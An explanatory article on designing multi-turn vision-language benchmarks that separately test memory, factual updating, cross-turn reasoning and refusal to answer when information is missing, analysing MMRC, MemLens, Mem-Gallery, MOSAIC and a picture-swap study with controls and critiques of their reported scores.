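# Designing multi-turn benchmarks for vision-language models that separately test memory, factual updating, reasoning and refusal

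## The four abilities and how a multi-turn test is laid out

A vision-language model takes text and images as input and answers in text. Most people use one in conversation. They send a photo, ask about it, change the subject, correct something they said earlier, and come back to the photo much later. A multi-turn benchmark is a collection of such conversations, with questions whose right answers the designers already know. Researchers run many models through the same collection to compare them.

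Comparing models is the easy part. Finding out why one of them failed is harder, because a wrong price at turn 15 can come from losing track of the price, from using an old one, from multiplying badly, or from making up a figure that nobody ever gave. A single score for the conversation lumps all of these together. Designers therefore write separate questions for separate abilities, and four abilities turn up again and again:

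- Memory is finding and using something that somebody said or showed earlier in the conversation.
- Updating is replacing a fact that has changed since the user first stated it.
- Reasoning is combining information from several turns into an answer that no single turn contains.
- Refusal is declining to answer because the information is missing.

In conversational tests, refusal means correctly pointing out that the user never gave the information needed to answer. This is separate from the better-known meaning in AI, where a model turns down a request because it is harmful. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for programmers who build on its Claude models, a reply that ends in a "refusal" comes with the policy category that triggered it.

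### What the model receives

A turn is one user message and the model's reply. The designers score only the model's answer to the test question. The earlier turns build the history, which is everything in the conversation before that question, including the images and the model's replies.

The typical commercial model retains nothing between turns. Anthropic tells programmers to send the full conversation with every request. OpenAI also treats each request as independent, so the program has to append the model's earlier answers to the next input. Both companies can also store the conversation on their own servers so that the program doesn't have to resend it. OpenAI still charges for all the earlier input in that case, which suggests that the model still processes it on every turn.

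In these tests, "memory" mostly means finding and using something that is still in the input. When a model gets an early detail wrong, the detail was usually still available, but the model failed to find it, misread it or relied on something else.

A model's input length is counted in tokens, and images use many of them. According to Anthropic's *Vision* guide, Claude models divide a picture into squares of 28 by 28 pixels and use one token for each, so a picture of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels takes 36 × 36 = 1,296 tokens. The largest pictures take 4,784 on recent models. OpenAI uses squares of 32 by 32 pixels and a multiplier of 1.2 for its gpt-6-astra model, which comes to 1,229 tokens for a picture of 1,024 by 1,024. Ten photos of about this size take up more than 12,000 tokens before any text is added. The context window, the maximum number of tokens in one request, has to hold all of this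 plus the answer. Once a conversation outgrows the window, the application must drop or condense older turns, and a detail may be lost. Unless testers record exactly what went into each request, they cannot tell whether the model failed to use a detail or never received it.

*MemLens* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares models that read the whole history with agents that compress past content into an external store and retrieve pieces of it when a question arrives. The prompt in *Latent Multimodal Memory Reasoning* (2026) illustrates the second approach. It gives the answering model a block of retrieved memory contents, a short hint and the question. If the retrieval step returns a price from Monday but misses the correction from Tuesday, the answering model cannot update the price. A low score then reflects the performance of the whole system and may be only weak evidence about the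 answering model's own ability.

### Seven mugs and a teapot

In one example, a user sends a photo of 3 red and 4 blue mugs and writes that a mug costs 4 pounds. The conversation then turns to train times and a recipe for lentil soup. Several turns later, the user mentions that a mug now costs 5 pounds. A designer can end this history with any of four test questions.

| Test question | Right answer | Reading the photo | Memory | Updating | Reasoning | Refusal |
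|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How many red mugs were there? | 3 | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| What does a mug cost now? | 5 pounds | no | yes | yes | no | no |
| What do all the mugs cost now? | 35 pounds | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| What does the teapot cost? | The user never said | to rule out a price tag | to rule out an earlier mention | no | no | yes |

The evidence for a question is the turns or images that a person would need to answer it, so it differs from question to question. The photo is evidence for the number of red mugs but not for the current price. The trains and the soup are filler, meaning turns or images that lengthen the history but aren't needed for the answer. Each question should get its own fresh copy of the history. Otherwise, a model that has just answered "5 pounds" to the update question has already done half the work for the next one.

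The table's main lesson is in the third row, where a model must find the photo, count seven mugs and find the newer price before it can multiply to get 35 pounds. Suppose a model gets the number of mugs right 80% of the time and the current price right 75% of the time, that these failures are independent, and that it never makes a multiplication error. It will answer "35 pounds" about 60% of the time. Anyone who reads the scores by their labels would conclude that reasoning is its weakest ability, even though its arithmetic is perfect.

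A wrong answer can hint at the model's mistake. An answer of 28 pounds suggests that the model used the old price, and 15 pounds suggests that it counted only the red mugs. But 20 pounds could come from four blue mugs at the new price or five mugs at the old one, and the answer alone doesn't show which.

Updating also depends on memory, but the model only has to find the message with the new price. A model that overlooked the message with the old price would still answer "5 pounds" and get full marks for updating, without having replaced anything.

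The teapot question has the opposite problem, because a model that lost the entire conversation would say it doesn't know and score as well as one that checked the conversation and found no price. Refusal questions are therefore informative only alongside questions that do have an answer, where a model that habitually says it doesn't know loses marks.

So four labels do not by themselves give four separate measurements. Some designers accept this and deliberately test abilities together. *MultiChallenge* (Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025), a text-only test of 273 conversations, includes one in which a user mentions a girlfriend's nut allergy while looking for a restaurant and later asks for dessert recipes. The model must find the allergy and recognize that it matters, though the last message doesn't mention it. This fairly represents what users want, but it cannot show which of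 the two steps failed.

A designer who does want to know needs extra versions of the same item:

- An evidence-only control gives the model the evidence without the filler. For the total price, it keeps the photo and the two price messages and drops the trains and the soup. A model that says 35 pounds here and 28 in the full conversation can count and multiply.
- A single-turn counterpart asks the same question in one message with all its evidence supplied: the photo, a sentence giving the old price and the new one, and the request for a total.
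- A matched pair consists of two test items that share question, evidence and answer and differ in one chosen respect, say four turns of soup against forty.

These controls also catch errors in perception. Anthropic and OpenAI both warn that their models' object counts may be approximate. Seven mugs should be few enough to count, but if a model wrongly counts four red mugs while it has the photo, the error is in perception rather than memory.

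The model's own replies also complicate the test. Suppose it responded to the photo by complimenting the "eight lovely mugs". In a self-generated history, which contains the tested model's own earlier replies, that mistake stays in the input, and a final answer of 40 pounds may come from rereading the compliment. A fixed history avoids this because the designers write every reply in advance and give the same text to every model. Anthropic's interface allows this, since earlier assistant turns need not come from Claude. *MT-Bench-101* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a text-only test with 1,388 dialogues, uses fixed histories partly for fairness, so that each model answers from the same starting point. Fixed histories are somewhat less realistic, because in real use the model writes its own earlier replies.

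Finally, the benchmark needs a way to mark answers. "Thirty-five quid" and "£35 in total" are both right, but exact string matching would reject at least one of them. Most designers use a judge model, which is a language model that marks free-form answers against a reference answer.

### MMRC, the first large case with images

*MMRC* (Xue, Tang and colleagues, 2025) applies this kind of layout to conversations with pictures on a large scale. It has 28,720 questions and 5,120 conversations, which average 15.2 turns and 4.65 images each. The conversations come from real use of DialogFlow, a chat platform the team built. They offered 20 models on it from April 2024 and collected 87,912 raw dialogues from 354 users over eight months. The paper's title describes the conversations as "real-world", but the users were a fairly narrow group, mostly students and staff at a university, aged 18 to 47.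 Annotators removed private and offensive material and wrote questions and answers by hand for the remaining conversations.

Each item is a triplet (S, q, a). The history S is a sequence of pairs (t₁, R₁), …, (tₙ, Rₙ), where tᵢ is the user's message at turn i and Rᵢ is the model's reply. A user message can contain text, an image or both. The set q holds six questions, one for each ability, and a holds the human-written answers. The model produces answers p, and the scorers compare each pᵢ with the matching aᵢ. Six questions for each of 5,120 conversations would make 30,720, but the actual total is 2,000 lower, so some conversations must have fewer than six. Update questions are the least common, at 4,561, perhaps because users in ordinary chats don't always change a fact they gave earlier.

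The formula defines Rᵢ only as "the model's response", which could mean the reply the original user saw or a new one from the model under test. In the pseudo-code for a later experiment in the paper, the tested model writes the replies itself. If the same applies here, the conversation history would be different for every model.

Three of the six abilities are kinds of memory. Information extraction means retrieving specific facts from text or images, image management means remembering image details and which image each came from, and memory recall means retrieving earlier interactions and details about the user. These three seem to overlap, since a question like "how many red mugs were there?" could fall under any of them. The other abilities are cross-turn reasoning, information update and answer refusal, which match the remaining rows of the mug table.

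GPT-4o, acting as judge model, marked the answers from 0 to 5. These are the scores for people and for seven of the 20 models:

| | Information extraction | Image management | Memory recall | Information update | Cross-turn reasoning | Answer refusal | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.79 | 4.87 | 4.77 | 4.82 | 4.78 | 4.80 | 4.81 |
| GPT-4o | 4.35 | 4.12 | 4.31 | 4.28 | 4.38 | 3.06 | 4.08 |
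| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.12 | 3.89 | 3.88 | 3.98 | 4.04 | 3.21 | 3.86 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.96 | 3.94 | 4.16 | 3.75 | 3.90 | 3.11 | 3.80 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-72B | 4.06 | 3.24 | 4.17 | 4.01 | 4.08 | 2.52 | 3.68 |
| MiniCPM-8B | 4.08 | 3.47 | 3.65 | 2.98 | 3.94 | 3.78 | 3.65 |
| Qwen2VL-72B | 3.17 | 2.73 | 2.81 | 2.78 | 4.17 | 1.32 | 2.83 |
| LLaVA-V1.5-7B | 0.91 | 0.52 | 0.22 | 0.31 | 1.08 | 0.28 | 0.55 |

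GPT-4o scored highest overall but well below people, and it was clearly weakest on refusal. MiniCPM-8B, a small model that trails GPT-4o on everything else, beat it on refusal by 0.72 points, a difference that an overall average hides.

Qwen2VL-72B's result is stranger. It scores 4.17 on reasoning but only 2.81 on memory recall, even though reasoning should depend on memory. The two sets of questions probably draw on different evidence. In the mug conversation, the total price depends on the same facts that the simpler questions ask about, so a model that gets those facts wrong should also get the total wrong. In MMRC, a reasoning question may rest on two easy facts from recent turns, while the memory question beside it asks for an obscure one from the middle. The scores then partly reflect how hard each set of questions is, so it seems unsafe to read them as a profile of a model's strengths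 and weaknesses, as Xue and colleagues do.

They also sorted the wrong answers into four failure patterns. In the first, long-term memory degradation, a model leaves out details, misses an event entirely or blends it with something unrelated. This gets worse as conversations grow. In the second, inadequate updating of facts, a model treats a changed fact as fixed, stops at an intermediate version after several changes, or merges the old fact with the new.

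In the third pattern, called "accumulated assumption of error propagation", a mistake early in a chain of reasoning spoils what follows. Xue and colleagues trace these mistakes to three sources: the model misunderstood the dialogue, lost earlier information, or kept reasoning from an outdated fact. The last two are failures of memory and updating that appear as reasoning errors, as in the example of the 28 pounds. Xue and colleagues classified the errors after the fact and ran no experiment to check whether repairing the memory also restores the reasoning, but their classification fits the table of requirements well.

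The fourth pattern is answering when the model should refuse. Some models answer although nothing in the conversation bears on the question, some invent details, and some rely on an unrelated detail, such as pricing the teapot at 5 pounds because the mugs cost that much. Xue and colleagues add that larger models in the same family refuse less well even as they improve overall. Their scores support this for Qwen2VL, where the refusal score falls from 2.33 in the smallest version to 1.57 and then 1.32 in the largest. But the score rises with size in mPLUG-Owl3, from 1.51 to 2.09 to 2.91, and also in LLaVA-Next and VILA1.5, so the decline looks specific to some families.

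Another experiment in the paper bears on whether the abilities are separate. A second model took notes on the user's messages during the conversation, and the tested model received these notes with each test question. Across six models, memory recall rose by 0.97 points on average, information extraction by 0.88, updating by 0.84 and refusal by 0.52. A single aid would be expected to raise all four scores if all four sets of questions depend on finding things in the history. The note-taker was also instructed to overwrite outdated facts, so it did some of the updating before the tested model saw the question, and the gain of 0.84 cannot show that the tested model itself got better at updating. GPT-4o's reasoning score changed by only 0.03, though two of the smallest models gained more than half a point in reasoning.

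All 20 models date from 2024 or earlier, and Anthropic's list of models that accept images no longer includes Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A refusal score of 3.06 shouldn't be taken as evidence about the models of late 2026, but the layout of the test is still useful.

Xue and colleagues published the benchmark in July 2025. By their own comparison, no earlier conversation test had covered all six abilities. MT-Bench-101 had no images, and ConvBench had images but no more than three turns. The 2026 tests cover much the same abilities, but their histories are constructed more deliberately. For example, *Mem-Gallery* (2026) has nine tasks, including updating and refusal, and MemLens has histories of up to 256,000 tokens. In October, *MOSAIC* (2026) extended the format to video and audio and included 139 refusal controls.

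## Testing memory for text and images

The question about the red mugs tests visual memory only if the answer appears nowhere except in the photo. If the user had written "look at my three red mugs", a model that ignored the photo would still answer correctly.

Ren and colleagues designed MemLens, released in May 2026, to address this problem. They kept 789 of roughly 20,000 candidate questions, and most of the work went into making sure that the questions can't be answered without the evidence.

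### Building one question

The first step is to choose a fact. Google's Gemini-3-Pro writes a short paragraph on an everyday topic, such as the sights of San Francisco, naming at least two things that people could recognize in a photo. The program picks one of them, finds a picture of it on the web and replaces its name in the text, so that "Golden Gate Bridge" becomes "the bridge shown in the image". The text still contains the facts about the bridge, but only the picture shows which bridge it is. Gemini-3-Pro then writes a question and an answer from the altered paragraph, the picture and the original name.

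Next, Ren and colleagues add the fact to a MemLens history, which consists of sessions, or separate dated chats of about ten turns each. A stray sentence in an unrelated chat would stand out, so they generate a whole session around each fact, with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 playing the user and Gemini-3-Pro the assistant. The user mentions the fact only in passing. For example, someone with a new job asks about tax withholding and brings up the job later in the message. They put the picture right next to the words that refer to it, so that "the bridge" can't mean a bridge in some other photo.

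The assistant's replies can also leak the answer. If the assistant responded with "What a lovely view of the Golden Gate Bridge!", the name would be back in the text. The assistant is therefore prompted to acknowledge each photo briefly, without describing or analyzing it.

The evidence sessions then go into random positions among the filler. Some filler sessions are generated chats with pictures, made like the evidence, and others are text-only chats from two public collections, ShareGPT and UltraChat. The amount of filler sets the length of the history, from 32,000 to 256,000 tokens. The ratio of text to images stays constant throughout, because a model could otherwise use a cluster of photos to locate the evidence. The test question comes at the end.

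To check that the evidence doesn't stand out, Ren and colleagues trained a text classifier to tell evidence sessions from filler sessions. It reached an F1 score of 57.92%, which they describe as only marginally above chance. (F1 combines how many evidence sessions the classifier catches with how many of its picks are right.) This is reassuring because several published examples introduce the planted fact with "speaking of which", a cue the classifier should have detected if the filler didn't use it too. But the classifier looked only at text, and it seems to have compared the evidence only with the generated filler. The evidence and generated filler may both still look different from the borrowed chats, in which case a model could skip much of the history.

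A question can also be too easy for reasons unrelated to the history. One automatic filter removes the images and drops any question that can still be answered from the text. Another gives GPT-5.1 only the question and drops it if the model can answer from general knowledge.

Two of four human reviewers then judged each candidate. In a sample of 200, their decisions to accept or reject had a Cohen's kappa of 0.78, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Of the rejected candidates, 31% had a picture that wasn't critical to the answer, 28% had the wrong difficulty, 23% leaked the answer in the question, and 18% had more than one defensible answer. Reviewers also read all 2,145 evidence sessions and checked 500 of the 689 filler sessions with pictures for anything that might answer a question by accident.

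Even so, some guessable questions seem to remain. In one published example, the question is what shape Mount Fuji has in an artwork that a friend was studying. The answer is "triangular", which most people could guess without seeing the picture.

### Taking the pictures away

Ren and colleagues then tested whether the pictures really matter. For the 634 questions whose evidence includes images, they gave two models the evidence without any filler, once with the images and once without them:

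| | With images | Without images |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 93.13% | 1.74% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 89.42% | 1.89% |

Comparing scores with and without images shows that the questions are answerable and that the models need the images to answer them. Without this comparison, a score for visual memory would mean little, because a model could have answered from the text alone.

The table's score of 93.13% for GPT-5.4 is slightly off. That score isn't possible on 634 questions marked right or wrong, since 590 right answers would make 93.06% and 591 would make 93.22%. The model's scores by category fit 651 right answers out of all 699 answerable questions, which would put its score on the 634 at about 92.4%, and the drop is very large with either score.

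The scores near zero probably make the text look less informative than it is, though. The 634 questions include 91 that ask which of two durations is longer, and a model that guessed would get about 45 of these right. GPT-5.4 got 10 of the 194 questions about time right, and Gemini-3.1-Pro got 12, so both must have declined to answer most of them. The standard MemLens prompt tells models to reply "Insufficient information" when the conversation doesn't contain the answer, which would explain this if the test used the same prompt. The result then shows that the models declined to answer from the text, but the text may still contain useful hints, as in the Mount Fuji question. A version of the test that forces the model to guess and compares its score with chance would detect such hints.

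Models also predictably fail the questions without images, because the filters had already removed those that could be answered from the text alone. The test therefore shows that the filters worked.

In their review of earlier work, Ren and colleagues criticize two other benchmarks, LoCoMo (2024) and *Mem-Gallery*, for letting most questions be answered from text alone, but they give no figures there. *Mem-Gallery* provides some evidence for the criticism of LoCoMo. Adding visual information to several memory systems brought only small or inconsistent gains on LoCoMo, while images mattered much more for Mem-Gallery's own questions. *MOSAIC* also describes the images in LoCoMo as often non-essential and those in Mem-Gallery as critical to the task, even though it shares two authors with MemLens. The criticism of LoCoMo therefore looks well founded, but the criticism of Mem-Gallery is disputed.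 Running the image-removal test on Mem-Gallery's questions would do much to settle the question.

### Replacing words with pictures

Another approach is to present the same fact as text and as an image. Xue and colleagues took 100 MMRC conversations and replaced parts of the text with equivalent images. For example, "I visited the Eiffel Tower" became "I visited this place", followed by a photo of the tower. Models scored 26.3% higher overall on the text versions and 34.6% higher on the three memory abilities. Xue and colleagues suggest this is because images use more tokens and models train on far more text than images.

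The swap changes several things at once. The model now has to recognize the tower, which isn't a matter of memory. The history also gets longer, since a photo takes up far more tokens than the tower's name. And the photo is more ambiguous than the name, because "this place" could mean Paris, or the park in front of the tower.

Two more versions of each conversation would help separate these effects. One would keep the sentence "I visited the Eiffel Tower" and add an irrelevant photo of the same size. If scores fell there too, the extra tokens or the distraction would explain at least part of the drop. The other would test recognition by showing the photo and immediately asking for the name of the place. Without these tests, the 26.3% is good evidence that models do worse when a fact comes as a picture, but weak evidence that poorer memory for pictures is the cause.

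In MMRC, DeepSeek-V3 scored 3.98 out of 5 on image management, second only to GPT-4o among the 20 models and ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. This is strange because DeepSeek released V3 as a text-only model. Xue and colleagues say they used its API because the model was too large to run locally, but that doesn't explain how it received the images.

Another program may have turned the pictures into captions first, in which case the 3.98 reflects the combined performance of that program and DeepSeek-V3. Or DeepSeek-V3 may not have received the pictures in any form and found enough in the users' messages and the assistant's earlier replies, which would mean that many of the image questions don't need the images. Under either explanation, a model can do well on image management without seeing any pictures, so a high score is weak evidence of visual memory. Running the same questions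 with the images removed would help show which explanation is right.

### Seeing, finding and telling apart

Even when a question depends on a picture, a model can answer wrongly because it fails to see the detail, fails to find the picture in the history, or confuses the picture with a similar one. Ren and colleagues classified nearly 90% of the wrong answers to information-extraction questions, which ask for a specific fact from one session, as "visual" errors, but this category doesn't distinguish between failing to find an image and failing to read it.

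The evidence-only control gives the model just the photo and the question, so it tests whether the model can read the photo. Designers can compare that score with the score on the full history to test whether the model can also find the photo. GPT-5.4 answered 94.3% of the MemLens information-extraction questions correctly with the evidence alone, but only 69.5% with the shortest histories. Since it could read nearly all the pictures, most of the 25-point gap must have another cause. A likely one is that the model failed to find the right picture or picked the wrong one, since even the shortest histories contain about 20 images. Another control keeps the full history and adds a pointer to the question, such as "in the photo from March 3". If the model then answers correctly, it could read the picture but hadn't found it by itself.

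Testing whether a model confuses similar images requires a matched pair of conversations. In one, the user with the mugs later sends a second photo, with five red mugs and two blue ones. A model that answers "5" to a question about the first photo has probably used the second, though it may have miscounted. The other conversation replaces the second photo with one of a bicycle, at the same size and in the same position. If models do well with the bicycle and badly with the mugs over many such pairs, the similarity between the photos is the likely cause.

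MemLens includes some questions that require telling similar-looking things apart, but it excludes near-duplicate images within a question. *MOSAIC* requires main objects of the same kind to differ in at least two respects, such as color and material. These rules keep the right answers unambiguous, but they also remove the hardest cases. A good score may therefore not predict how well a model will serve a user who has sent forty photos of the same kitchen during a renovation.

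### What captions leave out

Many memory systems store captions in place of pictures. They write each caption before they receive the question, so it can leave out details needed for the answer. For example, "a shelf of colorful mugs" is a fair caption, but no later step can use it to determine that three of the mugs are red.

Ren and colleagues gave four text-only systems image captions from BLIP-2, a 2023 captioning model. In the shortest histories, these systems answered between 13% and 18% of the information-extraction questions correctly, while the 13 highlighted models that read the whole history, including the images, scored between 28% and 74%. Ren and colleagues attribute the gap to details that captions omit, such as counts, attributes and positions. But the systems also differ in their search steps and underlying models, and the paper acknowledges that the comparison doesn't separate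 these causes. Captions can't be the whole explanation, because M2A scored only 15% even though it takes in the original images and stores them as embeddings (lists of numbers that summarize a picture).

Caption quality may matter a lot. The text-based systems in *Mem-Gallery* received captions from the much newer GPT-5.1. The best of them scored 0.76 overall with the judge model, compared with 0.82 for the best system that kept the images. However, the questions in *Mem-Gallery* are different, and fewer of them may depend on fine detail.

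*MOSAIC* makes a cleaner comparison. It tests Gemini 3.5 on the same 784 answerable questions, with the same prompt and judge, while varying how the evidence reaches the model. The conversations also include video and audio, but all except four of the questions need an image.

| What the model receives | Score |
|---|---|
| The necessary facts, written out | 0.846 |
| The original images, video and audio | 0.783 |
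| Ordinary captions and transcripts of the same evidence | 0.690 |
| More careful descriptions of the same evidence | 0.704 |
| Original media that a search step found | 0.708 |
| The same search results, cut to fit a size limit | 0.670 |

Models score about 6 points lower when they have to see and hear the evidence than when they read the facts. Ordinary captions and transcripts lower scores by another 9 points. The more careful descriptions follow a fixed format meant to preserve positions, order and counts, but they recover only 1.4 points, which is within the margin of error. The search step lowers scores by nearly 8 points compared with supplying the right media directly, and the size limit lowers them by almost 4 more. Even with every fact written out, scores are about 15 points short of the maximum because of reading errors, badly formatted answers and mistakes by the judge.

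Captions do worst on spatial layout. On questions that depend on how things are arranged, such as which of two hiking poles leans higher, the original images beat a plain list of objects by 43.3 points. A description of the arrangement recovers 15.4 of those points, about a third.

Still, a system that keeps the original pictures can do worse than one that stores captions. With Gemini 3.5 answering the questions, a simple search over the original media scored 0.641, while A-MEM, which organizes captions into linked notes, scored 0.684. The reason seems to be the limit of three images, three videos and three audio clips per request. With the media search, the model received all the necessary evidence for only 47% of the questions, compared with 79% with A-MEM.

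*MOSAIC* also provides rare evidence of how filtering affects a benchmark. A different model first screened the questions by trying to answer them, and 740 of those it could answer passed. Human reviewers then restored 44 that the model had wrongly rejected. When Gemini 3.5 received the facts in writing, it scored about the same on both groups (0.846 and 0.845). With the original media, it scored 0.799 on the questions that had passed and only 0.520 on the restored ones. Screening out questions that a model can't answer apparently also removes images, videos and recordings that are hard to make out, so the remaining questions make models look better at perception than they are. The same effect may partly explain the high scores with images in MemLens, where a model also checked whether the picture was enough to answer each candidate question.

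## Testing whether outdated facts are replaced

An update question is about the current value of a fact that changed during the conversation. In the mug conversation, a model can answer "5 pounds" without finding the old price, or by always repeating the last price it read. A designer has to vary the history and compare the answers to distinguish these cases from real updating.

### What can change

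Researchers use "updating" for three different situations. The simplest is a change in the user's circumstances, such as a price or a favorite hat. The model has no other source for such a fact, so the correct answer is whatever the user said most recently.

Updates are harder to test with pictures. Suppose the user sends a second photo of a shelf, with only one red mug on it. If this is the same shelf a week later, the number of red mugs is now 1. If it is the user's sister's shelf, the old count is still correct. The photos alone don't show which is the case, so the user has to say. A designer can test both cases with a matched pair of conversations that use the same photos and differ only in the sentence sent with the second one.

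A conversation can also contradict something the model learned in training, for example when a user reports that a company has replaced a well-known logo. MMKC-Bench and MMKU-Bench cover conflicts of this kind. Because the old fact doesn't appear in the conversation history, the designer should first ask the question without any conversation and confirm that the model gives the old answer. Otherwise, the test can't show that the model replaced an outdated fact. Invented private facts, like the price of a mug, avoid this problem in a conversational test because the model can't have learned them beforehand.

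### Controls for one changed price

Each of these controls changes one thing about the mug conversation:

- The price never changes. A neutral sentence of the same length takes the place of the message about the new price, and the right answer is 4. This shows whether the model can find the original price at all.
- The price changes, but the question asks what a mug cost at first. The right answer is again 4, and it shows whether the old price is still retrievable.
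- The user states only the new price. If the model now answers 5 but fails when both prices are present, the old price is getting in the way.
- Something else changes. The user writes "a bowl now costs 5 pounds" instead of "a mug now costs 5 pounds", so a mug still costs 4. The two histories differ by a single word.
- The user makes a false correction, for instance by insisting that the photo shows five red mugs when it shows three. The model should stay with 3.

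The false correction concerns the photo and needs separate treatment. The other versions all concern the price, and together they distinguish several kinds of model:

| | Mug price changes | Price never changes | Old price asked for | New price alone | Bowl price changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces the price correctly | 5 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Forgot both prices | doesn't know | doesn't know | doesn't know | doesn't know | doesn't know |
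| Forgot only the old price | 5 | doesn't know | doesn't know | 5 | doesn't know |
| Never finds the new price | 4 | 4 | 4 | doesn't know | 4 |
| Finds the new price but keeps the old one | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Always takes the latest price | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Three of the six models get full marks on the ordinary update question in the first column. The question about the old price and the version with the bowl show which two of them should not have received full marks. Two models answer 4, but the column for the new price alone shows that one has a memory problem and the other read the new price but failed to use it.

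Real models are less consistent than these rows, so a designer needs many items and must count how often each pattern occurs. Whether forgetting the old price is a fault depends on the application. A memory system designed to overwrite outdated facts will fail the question about the old price, which is fine for quoting prices but bad for a customer who wants a refund of the original amount.

### Longer chains of changes

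MemLens has 116 update questions, each about a preference that the user changes three times. In one example from Ren and colleagues, the user mentions a favorite hat in four separate chats, each time with a photo, and the question is "What is my favorite hat now?" The answer is "baseball cap". Here too, the model has to identify the items from the pictures.

A model could answer the hat question with a simple search instead of following the chain of four messages. In the last message, the user presents a photo of "my favorite type of hat now", which nearly repeats the question, so a model could match these words and answer correctly without reading the other three. Another published question begins "Back when I liked it mainly for quick, filling meals" and so seems to ask for an earlier value, although Ren and colleagues write elsewhere that the right answer is always the latest one. Questions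 about earlier values would be a useful control, but they would need a separate score.

GPT-5.4 answered 75.86% of the update questions correctly when it received only the evidence, and 47.4% in the shortest histories. The evidence-only test left out some of the benchmark's questions, but the two percentages are consistent with 88 and 55 correct answers out of 116, so both apparently cover all the update questions. The model answered 33 fewer questions correctly when it had to find the evidence among filler, and it got 28 wrong even when it received only the evidence.

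Filler may not account for all of the 33. Ren and colleagues describe the evidence-only input in one place as bare facts with their pictures and in another as complete chats. If the model received bare facts, the input left out the rest of each chat as well as the filler.

The 28 remaining errors make updating stand out as difficult even without filler, since GPT-5.4 scored between 94% and 100% on the other kinds of answerable questions when given only the evidence. The model may have relied on old values, but it may instead have misidentified the last picture, since one grain or hat can look much like another, or used a name that the judge model didn't accept. Giving the model only the fourth message and its photo would help to distinguish these explanations. If it still failed on the same questions, the old values couldn't be the cause.

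Gemini-3.1-Pro appears to do better with the evidence alone, at 82.24%, but that score isn't possible on 116 questions. It matches 88 correct answers out of 107, so nine questions may be missing from the total. If those nine count as wrong, the two models tie. Gemini's scores in the full histories are also doubtful, because they are identical to Qwen3.5-122B's at all three lengths and two of the three are impossible on 116 questions.

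Ren and colleagues also sorted the wrong answers by type, which allows a rough check on how many were outdated. They label an answer "stale retrieval" when it closely matches a stored old value, such as "hummus" after the user has switched to spinach artichoke dip. In histories of 128,000 tokens, at most about one in ten update errors was labeled this way, because nearly 90% were put in the "visual" category, which excludes stale answers. Ren and colleagues nevertheless present stale retrieval as the typical error on update questions.

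The true share may be higher because the rule seems to compare the answer with only one of the three old values in each chain. It would also miss an answer that describes the old hat in different words. Even so, these results are weak evidence that models hold on to outdated facts, because most of the errors could just as well come from failing to find or recognize the last picture.

A model can also get a low update score because it often declines to answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 29.3% on the shortest histories, but it declined to answer more than half of the questions. It correctly answered 34 of the 54 questions it attempted, or 63%. Designers should count refusals separately, because a model that says it doesn't know the user's favorite hat has made a different mistake from one that names an old favorite.

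Xue and colleagues offer some evidence in MMRC that update scores fall as facts change more often. They also identify three types of update error. If a mug's price goes from 4 pounds to 5 and then to 6, a model that treats the price as fixed would answer 4, one that uses the intermediate version would answer 5, and one that merges old and new would answer something like "between 4 and 6 pounds".

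But MMRC's conversations come from real users, so those with many changes may also be longer or about harder topics. Each change also adds another number that the model can confuse with the right one. A cleaner test would include three messages about a price in every conversation and vary only how many of them contain a new price. The others would repeat the current price, as in "A mug still costs 4 pounds."

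### Resolving a conflict and noticing it

A model that always uses the latest value of a fact can answer many update questions without detecting that two messages conflict. *Mem-Gallery* therefore tests conflict resolution and conflict detection separately, with 81 questions for each. The resolution questions ask for a fact that changed during the conversation. The detection questions present a piece of information and ask whether it contradicts the conversation, and the model must answer "yes" or "no".

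The benchmark compares thirteen memory systems, all of which use Qwen2.5-VL-7B to write answers in the main results. The judge model scored how well they resolved conflicts on a scale from 0 to 1, with partial credit, and the scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.78. On detecting conflicts, all thirteen scored between 0.32 and 0.37, or 26 to 30 correct answers out of 81.

Tossing a coin would produce about 40 right answers, so poor memory can't fully explain the detection scores, which also fall within a narrow range. FIFO, a system that keeps only the most recent messages, was the worst of the thirteen at resolving conflicts, but only one system beat it at detecting them. The answering model most likely gives the same reply to nearly every detection question, whatever the memory supplies, and that reply is right about a third of the time.

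*Mem-Gallery* treats the low scores as a sign that memory systems need better ways to detect conflicts. That may be true, but if the answering model answers "no" to almost every question, a better memory won't raise its score. Reporting how many of the 81 correct answers are "yes", and how often each system answers "yes", would help. Balancing the set between "yes" and "no" answers would also help, because a model that always gives the same answer would then score 50% and be easy to spot.

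### When the picture changes and the explanation stays

A model's own text can still contain an outdated fact after the picture it came from is gone. *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 800 pairs of pictures that look alike but have different right answers. In one pair of geometry diagrams, an angle measures 60 degrees in the first and 50 in the second.

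The model receives the first picture and reasons to an answer. The researchers then replace the picture with the second one, keep the model's reasoning, add a sentence such as "Wait, let me check the image again", and let the model continue. The model processes the whole input afresh, so it can see the new picture in full but not the old one.

In another condition, the researchers end the model's reply after the original reasoning and add a new user message that asks it to check the image again. These are the results for the two versions of Qwen3-VL-235B. The Thinking version writes out long reasoning before it answers, and the Instruct version usually writes less:

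| | Thinking | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Second picture, no earlier reasoning | 88.8% | 81.1% |
| Picture swapped, model continues its own reply | 34.1% | 61.3% |
| Picture swapped, new user message asks it to check | 85.4% | 77.9% |

One table in the paper probably has its column labels reversed. It lists 88.8% as the score on the first picture, which would make that figure the wrong baseline for the comparison above. But by a separate count, the Thinking model got the first picture right in 675 of 800 cases, or 84.4%, so the comparison holds.

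The same model reads the new picture well without the old reasoning, so the picture isn't too difficult. Including more of that reasoning makes the failure worse. On questions from MathVista, one of the four collections that Shi and colleagues drew on, the Thinking model's score fell from 93.5% with no earlier reasoning to 53.5% with half of it and 29.5% with all of it. While continuing its own reply, the Thinking model detected a swap to a completely unrelated picture in only 35.6% of cases, compared with 98.3% after a new user message. The similarity of the pictures therefore isn't the main cause either.

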